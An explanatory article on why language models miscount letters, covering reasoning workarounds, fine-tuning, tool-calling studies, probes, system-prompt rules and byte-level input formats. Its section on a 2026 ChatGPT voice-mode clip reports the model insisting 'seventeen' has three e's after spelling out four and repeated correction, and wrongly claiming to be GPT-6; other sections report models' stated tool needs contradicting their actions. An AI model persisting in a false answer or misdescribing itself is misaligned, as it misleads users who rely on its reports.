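Let *m* be 1 if letter *i* is an r and 0 otherwise. The total after that letter is

$$c_i = c_{i-1} + m_i$$

When a model spells out a word and keeps a running total of the r's, each pass only has to recall one letter, compare it with r and add 0 or 1 to the previous total. The model then copies the last total as its answer. Without the running total, it can still miscount after spelling the word correctly.

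*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested how much it helps models to write out their reasoning before answering. When asked directly how often a letter occurs in a word, GPT-4o was right for 82.4% of 500 words, and eight open models were right for 27.2% to 60.8%. Rewording the question did not solve the problem, even when Claude improved the wording. The researchers then compared worked examples in the prompt, training on counting data, and reasoning before the answer. Reasoning was the most reliable, and with it GPT-4o made no errors on any of the four letter tasks. No errors in 500 words means that the true error rate is probably below 0.6%.

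The success of reasoning doesn't show why the models had failed without it, because written steps both supply the letters and make counting easier. The paper tested three explanations for the failures, including tokenization and a lack of practice with letters. It spelled out film reviews and tweets letter by letter, found that models could still judge the sentiment with only slightly less accuracy, and concluded that lack of practice was not to blame. But the models could see the letters in this test. Joining visible letters into words is a different skill from recovering the letters of a token, so the test provides little evidence about whether models have had enough practice to count the letters in "strawberry".

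GPT-4o and Llama 3 became less accurate as words got longer, starting at about ten letters. Among words of equal length, the number of different letters made no clear difference to accuracy. This does not support the third explanation, that words with many different letters overload the model.

Writing before answering does not always help, since thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes in one version of that test. But for counting letters, GPT-4o had a nearly perfect workaround in 2024, when ChatGPT still usually gave the wrong answer for "strawberry".

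### Training the count into the model

Conde and colleagues tried to make the workaround unnecessary. They picked two sets of 7,790 English words and trained GPT-4o on one set, giving it each word with its number of r's. On the other set, wrong answers fell from 1,188 to 57. They then trained one version on counts of the letter a and another on counts of the letter m. The table shows how often each version gave a wrong count.

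| Training | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| On r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| On a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| On m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The tokenizer stayed the same throughout, so GPT-4o's tokens did not make accurate counting impossible. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and added them up, as Boman's proof allows. But training on r also removed 86% of the errors in counting m's, which knowing the number of r's in each token can't explain, so the model seems to have also learned something more general about getting from tokens to letters. It is unclear why this didn't carry over to counting a's, which improved only when the researchers trained the model on that letter directly.

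Training of this kind fixes the tasks that developers think of. It doesn't help the model recognise which of its other answers are unreliable.

### Letting a program count

A model that can run code doesn't need to know how a word is spelled to count its letters. It only has to copy the word into a line of Python, such as `"strawberry".count("r")`. The software converts the model's tokens back into characters before the program starts, so Python receives ten letters and returns 3.

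*LLM The Genius Paradox* found that when models specialised in programming were asked for code, they could write Python that counted perfectly. When asked only for the count, they did not use this workaround and did no better than the general models they were built from.

A program needs correct input from the model. The count will be wrong if the model silently corrects an unusual spelling while copying it, or if the word is a glitch token the model can't repeat. The model also has to interpret the result. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama 3.2 3B a calculator for school mathematics problems with very large numbers. When they allowed calls on 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. When they let it call freely, it used the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2%.

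### Do models call tools when they need them?

Three studies from May 2026, including the one by Wu and colleagues, measured whether models call tools at the right times. None included questions about letters, but all three covered arithmetic, which is hard for models partly because of how tokenizers split numbers.

Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, since a product that defeats a small model may be easy for a large one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore had each model *f* answer each problem *x* ten times without a tool, and defined the need for one as

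$$n_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all ten answers are right} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then offered four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from simple additions to long expressions with brackets. The table is calculated from their counts. A mismatch is a call the model didn't need or one it needed but didn't make.

| Model | Problems that need the calculator | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatches |
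|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Three of the models called the calculator roughly twice as often when they needed it as when they didn't, so their calls were somewhat related to need. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it. A model that never called the calculator would have mismatches only on the problems in the first column, so every model except Llama 3.1 8B would have had fewer mismatches without any calls.

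That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the measure treats both kinds of mismatch alike, even though a needless calculator call wastes a moment and a missing one often leads to a wrong answer. The definition of need is also strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one error in ten runs, but answering such a problem directly is not a serious mistake.

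*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test called When2Tool, with 18 kinds of task. They involve calculating, knowing a fact or following a procedure without losing track. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions. Arithmetic, for example, ranges from 20 + 20 to sums and products in the trillions. The six models tested, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task.

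Instructions did little to make the calls more selective. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models made fewer calls, but average accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and by 11.1 points on hard ones, where tools were most needed. Sun and colleagues also told the models to consider first whether they needed a tool. Llama 3.3 70B then dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it correctly wrote that it needed to call a tool but failed to produce a valid call.

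Even a necessary call can be useless. Wu and colleagues define the usefulness of a tool for a question as the model's score with the tool minus its score without it:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

The study tested seven models on six tasks, with a search engine or a calculator. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real chats. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column uses the better result for each question, with or without a search.

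| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model decides | Share it searched | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither distinguished between questions. GPT-5.5 searched for only some questions, but scored no higher than it would have without searching. Searching worsened 32% of the descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B had got right on its own, while improving 44% of the rest.

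The hindsight column makes the models' choices look worse than they were, because picking the better of two results raises the score even when the difference between them is random. This matters most for GPT-5.5, the only one of the seven models that the researchers couldn't run with randomness switched off.

### What models say about their needs

A model might correctly judge which tools it needs when asked and still call tools out of habit. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' judgements with their actual tool use. They first asked each model to name the tools a task required, without letting it start the task. Separately, they gave it the task and recorded the tools it used.

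On tasks that did need a tool, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all named the right ones almost perfectly. The differences appeared on 398 tasks that needed none, such as translating or summarising a text:

| Model | Said that it needed no tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 often used tools after saying they didn't need them, while GPT-4o asked for tools and then didn't use them. Li and colleagues used general criteria to decide which tasks needed tools instead of testing each model, so a few of the "unnecessary" calls may have helped. That can't explain why a model's actions contradict its statements.

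In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success. In their first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

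The second experiment put a price on errors. A model received nine job offers in a row, each worth a dollar if it solved the task and costing a dollar if it failed. With an estimated chance of success *p*, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so it pays to accept whenever *p* is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and by the fifth offer accepted only about half. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as before and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were sensible given their own estimates. Their estimates were too high.

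In the third experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of a long programming task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models with reasoning traces did no better than those without. These results predate the leading models of 2026. The first two experiments also switched reasoning off so that the models could not solve the task before giving an estimate.

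Models can be overconfident and still make needless tool calls if they mostly don't base those calls on an assessment of their own ability. Otherwise, a model that overrates itself would be expected to ask for too little help. Sun and colleagues describe the default behaviour as using tools because they are available. The job-offer experiment had no tools, so the models had to rely on their own estimates to decide.

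If the same overconfidence applies to letters, it would explain why a model doesn't spell a word out before counting its letters. A model that estimates its chance of counting correctly at 95% has little reason to take that extra step, even if its real chance is 80%.

### Is the need visible inside the model?

Both Sun and Cheng argue that models have better information about what they need than their behaviour suggests. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's activations just before it answered. Given one task that the model failed without a tool and one that it solved without a tool, the probe scored the failed task higher 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

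They used the probe to start the model's reply with a short sentence stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but Llama 3.1 8B lost almost ten points of accuracy and Llama 3.3 70B gained about five.

Cheng and colleagues then used the probe to force or block the call. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. This is a large improvement for Llama, but for Qwen, never making the call would have reduced mismatches to about 14%.

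They also found that in most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether the model needed a tool and the model did the opposite, which they call a gap between knowing and doing. But the comparison favours this conclusion, because they had trained the probe on labels for that need, whereas nobody had trained the model's calls on them. The probe would probably be more accurate than the model's calls even if the model had never formed any judgement about itself.

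The probe may also be detecting visible signs of difficulty, such as long numbers, rather than self-knowledge. A probe that measured only the length of a problem would predict many arithmetic errors. Two results support this explanation. Cheng's probes worked worse on factual questions, whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones without using the model's own results. With nearly the same number of calls, accuracy was 82.2% using this probe and 84.8% using the original. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their original probe may depend partly on visible signs of difficulty.

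This limits how far the findings extend to questions about letters. People consider it hard to multiply two twelve-digit numbers and trivial to count the e's in a short word, and the texts that models learn from reflect this. A model that has picked up this human sense of difficulty will tend to ask for help with the multiplication but answer the letter question directly. Models are therefore probably least likely to anticipate failures caused by the input format, though no study has tested this by comparing the two kinds of task directly.

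### A line in Claude's prompt

Developers can tell a model about weak spots it doesn't recognise itself. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the instructions placed at the start of every conversation on the Claude website and in its apps. In November 2024, Anthropic used these to tell Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it could count words and letters accurately only if it wrote a number after each one. The model was to do this for short texts and, for long ones, to tell the user that it could give only an approximate count unless it copied everything out.

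The February 2025 version, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned this into an explicit order to assign a number to each word, letter or character before answering. The instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, dated 22 May 2025, contain no such order. They also omit an earlier, similar rule that made the model quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it.

While the line was in place, Claude carefully numbered letters because people at Anthropic had recognised the weakness and written the remedy into the prompt. A user who saw this might have wrongly concluded that Claude knew its own weakness. The 2024 version also correctly described the model's limits to it, so asking Claude whether it could count letters would not have tested self-knowledge either. Anthropic's instructions for the website and apps don't apply when developers access the model directly, so an evaluator who did this could have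 seen quite different behaviour from the same model.

The list gives no reason for the removal. Training may have made the line unnecessary, or the company may have decided that letter counting was no longer worth covering in the prompt. Claude 4.5 still miscounted in an example that Rabe and colleagues published, so the weakness remained at least partly. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without the line, and Claude Sonnet 4 without it, on the same few hundred words would show whether the newer model follows the practice without the instruction.

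### Three e's in "seventeen"

In September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", in a video described in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026). The model answered three, spelled the word correctly as S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n, and repeated that this made three. Husk objected several times that there were four. The model eventually replied "Alright", but when asked whether it now agreed, it said the answer was still three.

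The model's later answers can't be explained by letters being hidden from it, since it had just spelled out all four e's. The usual workaround is to spell out the letters while keeping a running count, but the model left out the count. According to an OpenAI employee who replied to Husk, voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand difficult questions to a stronger one. It didn't do so in the video. Husk asked why the user's repeated objections hadn't triggered the handover, and the employee called this a good point.

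The model also wrongly suggested that it was GPT-6. A single viral clip doesn't show how often voice mode makes such errors, but it does show that a model can fail to use a working remedy despite several corrections. The model would have had to treat the question as difficult before handing it over, and counting letters in a nine-letter word doesn't look difficult.

### Self-knowledge, habit or rule?

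A model that spells out a word before counting may be following an instruction from its developer. It may have learned in training that questions of this kind go with spelling. Or it may be responding to some internal sign that its direct answer is likely to be wrong. Only the last of these would help with a weak spot that nobody has noticed yet. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change | Developer's rule | Learned habit | Self-knowledge |
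|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the system prompt | The workaround disappears | It remains | It remains |
| Ask about an unfamiliar letter task | It appears only if the rule covers the task | It appears less often | It appears if the model is unreliable at the task |
| Make the model reliable at the task | It remains | It remains | It disappears |

There is direct evidence that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 had rules. Habit could explain why some models called tools on easy tasks because tools were available, and why some could write perfect counting code but didn't until asked. Developers may also have trained models on the strawberry question, which would produce a habit that applies to little beyond that question. The best evidence for self-knowledge is that most models predict their own success somewhat better than chance and that many call tools more often when they need them. But those results come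 from programming and arithmetic, where a task's appearance reveals a good deal about its difficulty.

The leading models of late 2026 can clearly work around these weak spots, since they solve nearly all the text tasks in Humanity's First Exam when they reason at length. But the user chooses the level of effort, and at the low setting GPT-6.2 Astra failed many text tasks that it could solve with more reasoning, so it evidently didn't compensate for the low setting when it needed to.

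To isolate self-knowledge, a researcher can compare tasks that look equally hard, for instance questions about words with the same length and frequency. Let *s* stand for such a group of tasks. The quantity of interest is

$$D = P(\text{workaround} \mid \text{fails alone}, s) - P(\text{workaround} \mid \text{succeeds alone}, s)$$

A rule or habit responds to how the question looks, so it should give a value near zero. A clearly positive value would mean the model uses the workaround more on words it would otherwise get wrong.

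The models that Conde and colleagues trained offer a neater test. Before training, GPT-4o was about equally bad at counting a's and m's, with 13.0% and 11.8% wrong. Training it to count r's reduced the errors on m to 1.6% but left those on a at 12.6%, although none of the training questions asked for a count of either letter. If this model had access to Python and some awareness of its own reliability, it should call Python more often for a than for m, whereas if it worked from habit, it should call Python equally often for both.

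## Would a different input format remove the failures?

Developers can change what the model receives instead of relying on workarounds. The changes range from splitting the same text differently, which takes almost no extra effort, to replacing tokens altogether, which requires a lot of new training.

### Splitting the same text differently

Changing only how the text is split into tokens has helped most with arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its tokenizer normally splits 8492079913 as 849·207·991·3. When they grouped the digits from the right instead, as 8·492·079·913, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, removing 53% of the errors. Adding commas had helped GPT-3.5 in the same way, but that also changed the text.

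Single-character tokens helped less on letter tasks, removing only about a fifth of Llama's letter-counting errors. They lowered scores on CUTE, a test of letter-level skills, for Llama, OLMo 2 (by 5.7 points) and Qwen2.5 (by 8.8 points). Scores should have risen if the main obstacle were that ordinary tokens hide the letters.

One possible reason is that models put the words back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split general-knowledge questions into single characters and compared the models' activations with their embedding tables. They counted a standard token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. The table gives the range across four sets of questions.

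| Model | Standard tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% to 97% | 4 to 8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% to 55% | 2 to 9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% to 71% | 31 to 36 points |

To test whether the models use these rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of the activations that pointed towards each word's token. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. The subtraction always continued to the last layer, so starting early changed more layers, which accounts for part of the difference. But blocking attention between the characters of a word in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy, which supports their explanation.

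Word recovery doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama rebuilt more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. The study also included no letter tasks. Still, it suggests why separate characters help less than expected. A model trained on whole tokens has learned to work with words and has had little practice working with their letters.

ByteSampler, which Hayase and colleagues built for prompts that end inside a token, can also make an existing model write one byte at a time. It adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that continue with the same byte. But the model still computes with tokens, so ByteSampler gives it no new information about spelling.

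### Adding the spelling to the embedding

Rabe and colleagues keep the tokens but build each token's spelling into its embedding. Besides the usual table with one row per token, their model has a table with 256 rows, one for each value of a byte. The model looks up the token's first 16 bytes in this table, rotates each row by an amount that depends on the byte's position, and adds the rows up. Without the rotation, "cat" and "act" would have the same sum. The final embedding is the average of the ordinary one and this sum:

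$$\mathbf{e}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{e}_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\,\mathbf{b}_i\right)$$

Here **b**ᵢ is the row for the *i*-th byte, *R*ᵢ is the rotation for that position, and α keeps the two parts at a similar size. The text takes no more tokens than before, so the extra computation is negligible.

An experiment compared two models of about 800 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same text, one with "spelling bee embeddings" and one without. Each question came with three worked examples.

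| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% | 17% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% | 7% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting improved by 14.8 percentage points and position by 5.9, but most errors remain. Position improved less even though the correlations from larger models suggested that tokens interfere with it more. The sum may convey which letters a token contains better than it conveys their order. Leaving out the rotation barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, so most of the general benefit doesn't depend on order either.

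When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversal needs a procedure that access to the letters doesn't provide. The forward copies support this because a model that had learned the procedure but got a few letters wrong would have written a garbled reversal. But the letters weren't reliably available either. A model that names a single letter correctly 16% of the time could hardly reverse a whole word, even if it had learned how. It also had to write the answer in combinations of ordinary tokens that it had rarely seen. The result therefore shows that adding spelling to the input isn't enough for a small model, but it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to hidden letters.

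### Giving the model bytes

A byte-level model's vocabulary is the 256 byte values plus a few special markers. It has no merged tokens, so "strawberry" takes up ten positions and each r has the same number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and token-based models on roughly the same amount of text. On CUTE, the byte models scored 99.2% with 200 million parameters and 99.9% with 3 billion, while the token models scored 69.9% and 80.8%.

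The byte model's advantage probably doesn't come only from having individual letters as input, since it also runs its network about four times as often on the same text. These scores can't be compared with those from other studies. The 200-million-parameter token model scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B did in Zheng's tests, which suggests that its test was easier or that it had some training on similar tasks.

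In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that how much a model has practiced such tasks matters a great deal. They took models of about 400 million parameters and, after general training, trained each one further, either on letter tasks alone or on ordinary text with 1% letter tasks mixed in. Some of their designs process part of the text at word level to save time.

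| Design | CUTE after letter tasks alone | CUTE after 1% letter tasks | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers alternating, half of each | 95.9% | 43.1% | 1.45 |
| Word layers after the first byte layer, three-quarters of the total | 92.0% | 17.8% | 1.87 |
| Tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.62 |

Using bytes instead of tokens removed 95% of the errors with concentrated practice, but only 34% with a little practice. A model needs both the letters and a procedure for using them, which would also explain why spelling bee embeddings did so little for reversal.

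Edman and Fraser also cite a natural experiment in Amharic. Tokenizers usually have no merged tokens for its script, so token-based models receive it as bytes. Some of these models scored close to 100% on letter tasks in Amharic after seeing a few examples, even though their training data contained very little Amharic.

### Converting a current model

Training a large byte model from scratch is expensive, but a developer can convert an existing model. Zhang, Tong and colleagues reported doing this with Qwen3.8-27B in *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026). The model's vocabulary already contained the 256 single bytes, so they deleted almost all the other tokens, cutting it from 248,320 entries to 384. They left the rest of the network unchanged, then trained the model on 4.8 billion bytes of encyclopedia text, dictionary entries and the original model's own answers. This took about 1,430 hours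 of processor time, spread over eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Task | Tokens, no thinking | Bytes, no thinking | Tokens, thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE, average of 14 tasks | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Chinese character tasks, average of 15 | 54.4% | 64.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Reverse a Chinese text | 6.0% | 25.5% | 59% | 93% |

Without thinking, byte input removed 35% of the errors on CUTE. Accuracy rose most on replacing a letter, from 37.2% to 71.2%. The byte model still reached only 22.5% on swapping two letters, so visible letters didn't make up for the lack of written steps. Thinking alone removed 57% of the errors, and thinking with byte input removed 65%. On Chinese reversal, the two changes helped most when combined, as separate letters and written steps had when GPT-4o mini counted a's.

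The byte model got extra training that the original model didn't, including a dictionary of Chinese characters, so some of its gain may come from that. With thinking on, both models often reached their length limit before finishing, so those scores are probably too low. On one CUTE task, deleting a word, this happened in 36 of 100 answers with tokens and 43 with bytes.

Conversion also damaged other skills. With thinking, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97.0% to 93.0%. When asked which Chinese character sounds like a given one, the original model was right 96.5% of the time and the byte model 57.5%. The three bytes of a Chinese character identify it completely, but the model had learned most pronunciations for tokens that conversion removed. In a small test in 22 languages without thinking, the original wrote acceptable text in 21 and the byte model in 11, probably because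 the new training text was only in Chinese and English.

Byte models can also make mistakes that tokens prevent. A token model normally produces a multiplication sign as a single token, but a byte model has to predict two bytes. Zhang and colleagues saw one of their earlier byte models get the first byte right and the second wrong, which produced an unrelated symbol.

### Letting the model form its own chunks

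Several designs read and write bytes but do most of their computing on longer chunks. A small encoder reads the bytes, a rule decides where each chunk ends, and a large main network processes one list of numbers per chunk. A small decoder then turns the main network's output back into bytes. Unlike tokens, the chunks don't have to come from a fixed set, and their numbers are calculated from their bytes.

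The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from researchers at Meta, starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. As *KazByte* (2026) explains, a small extra model estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of each possible next byte *v* and calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v)\log p(v)$$

A new chunk begins when *H* exceeds a set threshold. After "strawb" the next letter is almost certain, so it stays in the same chunk. After a space, many letters are possible, so a new chunk is likely to start.

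H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns during training where to divide text. It compares each byte's activations with those of the previous byte and tends to place a boundary where they differ. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) explains that H-Net can repeat the process on its own chunks. If each of two stages cuts the sequence to a third of its length, the main network processes one-ninth as many positions.

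In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token-based model Olmo 3 into a model, also called Bolmo, that learns to copy the tokenizer's boundaries. It looks one byte ahead to do so, because whether a tokenizer ends a token after "wor" depends on whether "ld" follows. The conversion used less than 1% of the text developers normally use to train a model. The table gives the team's CUTE scores for these and other designs.

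| Model | How it groups bytes | Score at about 7 billion parameters | Score at about 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo | Copies a tokenizer's boundaries | 78.6% | 60.0% |
| HAT | By word | 54.2% | – |
| BLT | Where the next byte is hard to predict | 52.3% | 37.6% |
| H-Net | Learns boundaries in training | – | 17.4% to 24.2% |
| EvaByte | No grouping | 50.8% | – |
| Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 | Ordinary tokens | 56.9% | 27.5% |

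At the larger size, Bolmo was the only byte-level model to beat Olmo 3, which uses ordinary tokens. The other byte-level models had probably trained on less text than Olmo 3, so the table doesn't show that bytes are worse than tokens. Still, byte input alone clearly doesn't make a model good at working with letters.

Most of Bolmo's lead also appears to come from its training text, to which Minixhofer and colleagues added examples of CUTE-style tasks. Edman and Fraser report a score of 72.9% for its token-based counterpart, Olmo 3, instead of 56.9%, apparently because they used a version that had trained further on the same text. If so, the further training accounts for 16 points of the improvement and the byte format for about 6.

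*Toward LLMs That Understand Misspellings* reports a much higher score for BLT, 99.9% on CUTE's spelling task. However, spelling is only one of CUTE's tasks, and the token-based Qwen3.8-27B scored 100% on it.

Chunks can bring back part of the original problem, because the main network again receives several letters as one unit. In the 400-million-parameter comparison, the design most like BLT and Bolmo did worse than the token model when only 1% of the training text was letter tasks. Edman and Fraser traced much of the loss to attention. A smaller model with ten of its twelve layers at word level scored 0% after concentrated practice on letter tasks. It scored 64% when they let attention work on bytes again and kept the rest of those layers at word level.

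### What finer input costs

Processing bytes takes more steps than processing tokens, and each step takes about as long. On the same graphics card, Qwen3.8-27B wrote 115 English characters per second with tokens and 24 with bytes. The token version took 4.5 seconds to start answering a Chinese prompt of 65,536 bytes, and the byte version took 29.6 seconds. Less well-tuned software caused part of the byte version's delay.

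Wang and colleagues found that models reading bytes predicted text better than models reading tokens when both had the same number of parameters, but worse when both were trained with the same amount of computation. Running a token model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so the advantage of bytes in general prediction seems to come largely from the additional computation.

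Better software could make byte models faster. Most bytes are easy to guess from the ones before them, so a small helper can draft several at once for the main model to check. Zhang and colleagues estimate from tests on other hardware that this would bring the byte version to 70–80% of the original's speed for a single user, and to about 40% with 16 users at once. Chunked models can be faster than token models if the chunks are long enough. Bolmo became faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per chunk, but longer chunks lower its accuracy.

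The largest byte-level model published by late 2026 appears to be a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The company Aleph Alpha describes it in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), along with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words. Both use the HAT design, which groups bytes by word. The company reports better results than the original Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, but it didn't optimise the models for mathematics or code, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Serving many users at once was also harder, because the software must track bytes and words separately and words differ in length.

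### Giving the model a picture of the text

Text can also reach a model as a picture, cut into image patches. "Doctor" and the misspelling "doctro" then produce similar inputs.

Giving the model text as an image doesn't necessarily separate the letters. One of Qwen3-VL's visual tokens covers 32 × 32 pixels, so if letters are 8 pixels wide and lines are 16 pixels high, it contains eight characters, four on each of two lines. Larger type would give each letter its own visual token, but the text would then need at least as many tokens as it has letters.

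Minixhofer and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative to tokens but didn't include it in their comparison, so its effect on letter tasks is unclear. Models' errors in reading text in ordinary pictures are a reason to doubt that it would help. The models that read "cirto" as "grito" replaced an unfamiliar string with a familiar word, and letter tasks require reading the exact letters.

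The output format also matters when models read text in pictures. Wang and colleagues connected their language models to a vision encoder and tested them on OCRBench, which measures this ability. At 3 billion parameters, the version that output bytes scored 42.4% and the one that output tokens scored 34.7%.

### A new format, or reasoning and tools?

A new format would help the strongest models little on the text tasks that made the problem famous. GPT-6.2 Astra already answers almost all of Humanity's First Exam's mathematical and algorithmic questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting. Reasoning also takes extra compute only on questions where the model uses it, whereas reading input as bytes slows down every answer.

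A rough calculation shows when each is cheaper. Suppose an ordinary answer is *n* tokens long. Writing it in bytes takes about 4*n* steps, or 3*n* more than before. If a share *q* of questions needs a reasoning trace of *R* tokens, reasoning adds *qR* steps per question on average, so it is cheaper as long as

$$q < \frac{3n}{R}$$

If answers are 300 tokens long and reasoning traces are 3,000, reasoning only when a question needs it takes less compute than switching to character-level input, unless more than 30% of questions need it. Few users ask about letters that often. Calling a program to count the letters would usually take even less compute.

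The calculation assumes that the model reasons or calls a tool when it needs to, but models do this unreliably. A byte-level model receives each letter as input whether or not it recognises the question as difficult. This is the best argument for changing the format, and it applies mainly to fast, cheap settings and to small models. Work that depends on individual characters, such as editing DNA sequences, could also justify the change, because the model would otherwise need a reasoning trace for nearly every answer.

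Byte input would also prevent glitch tokens and, in English, prompts that end inside a token, but both problems already have remedies that don't change the model.

Spelling bee embeddings are the easiest change to justify on computational grounds. They improved general text prediction about as much as 8% more training computation would, and this advantage held for models with 40 million to 800 million parameters. Nobody seems to have published a test on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

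No leading developer appears to have moved away from tokens. In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading models still relied on them exclusively. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, both released in 2026, have conventional token vocabularies. The tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can produce more tokens than its predecessor for the same text, but the increase is much smaller than the roughly fourfold increase that bytes would bring. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the full design of their newest closed models, so outsiders can't rule out that some of them give the network information about spelling in addition to tokens.
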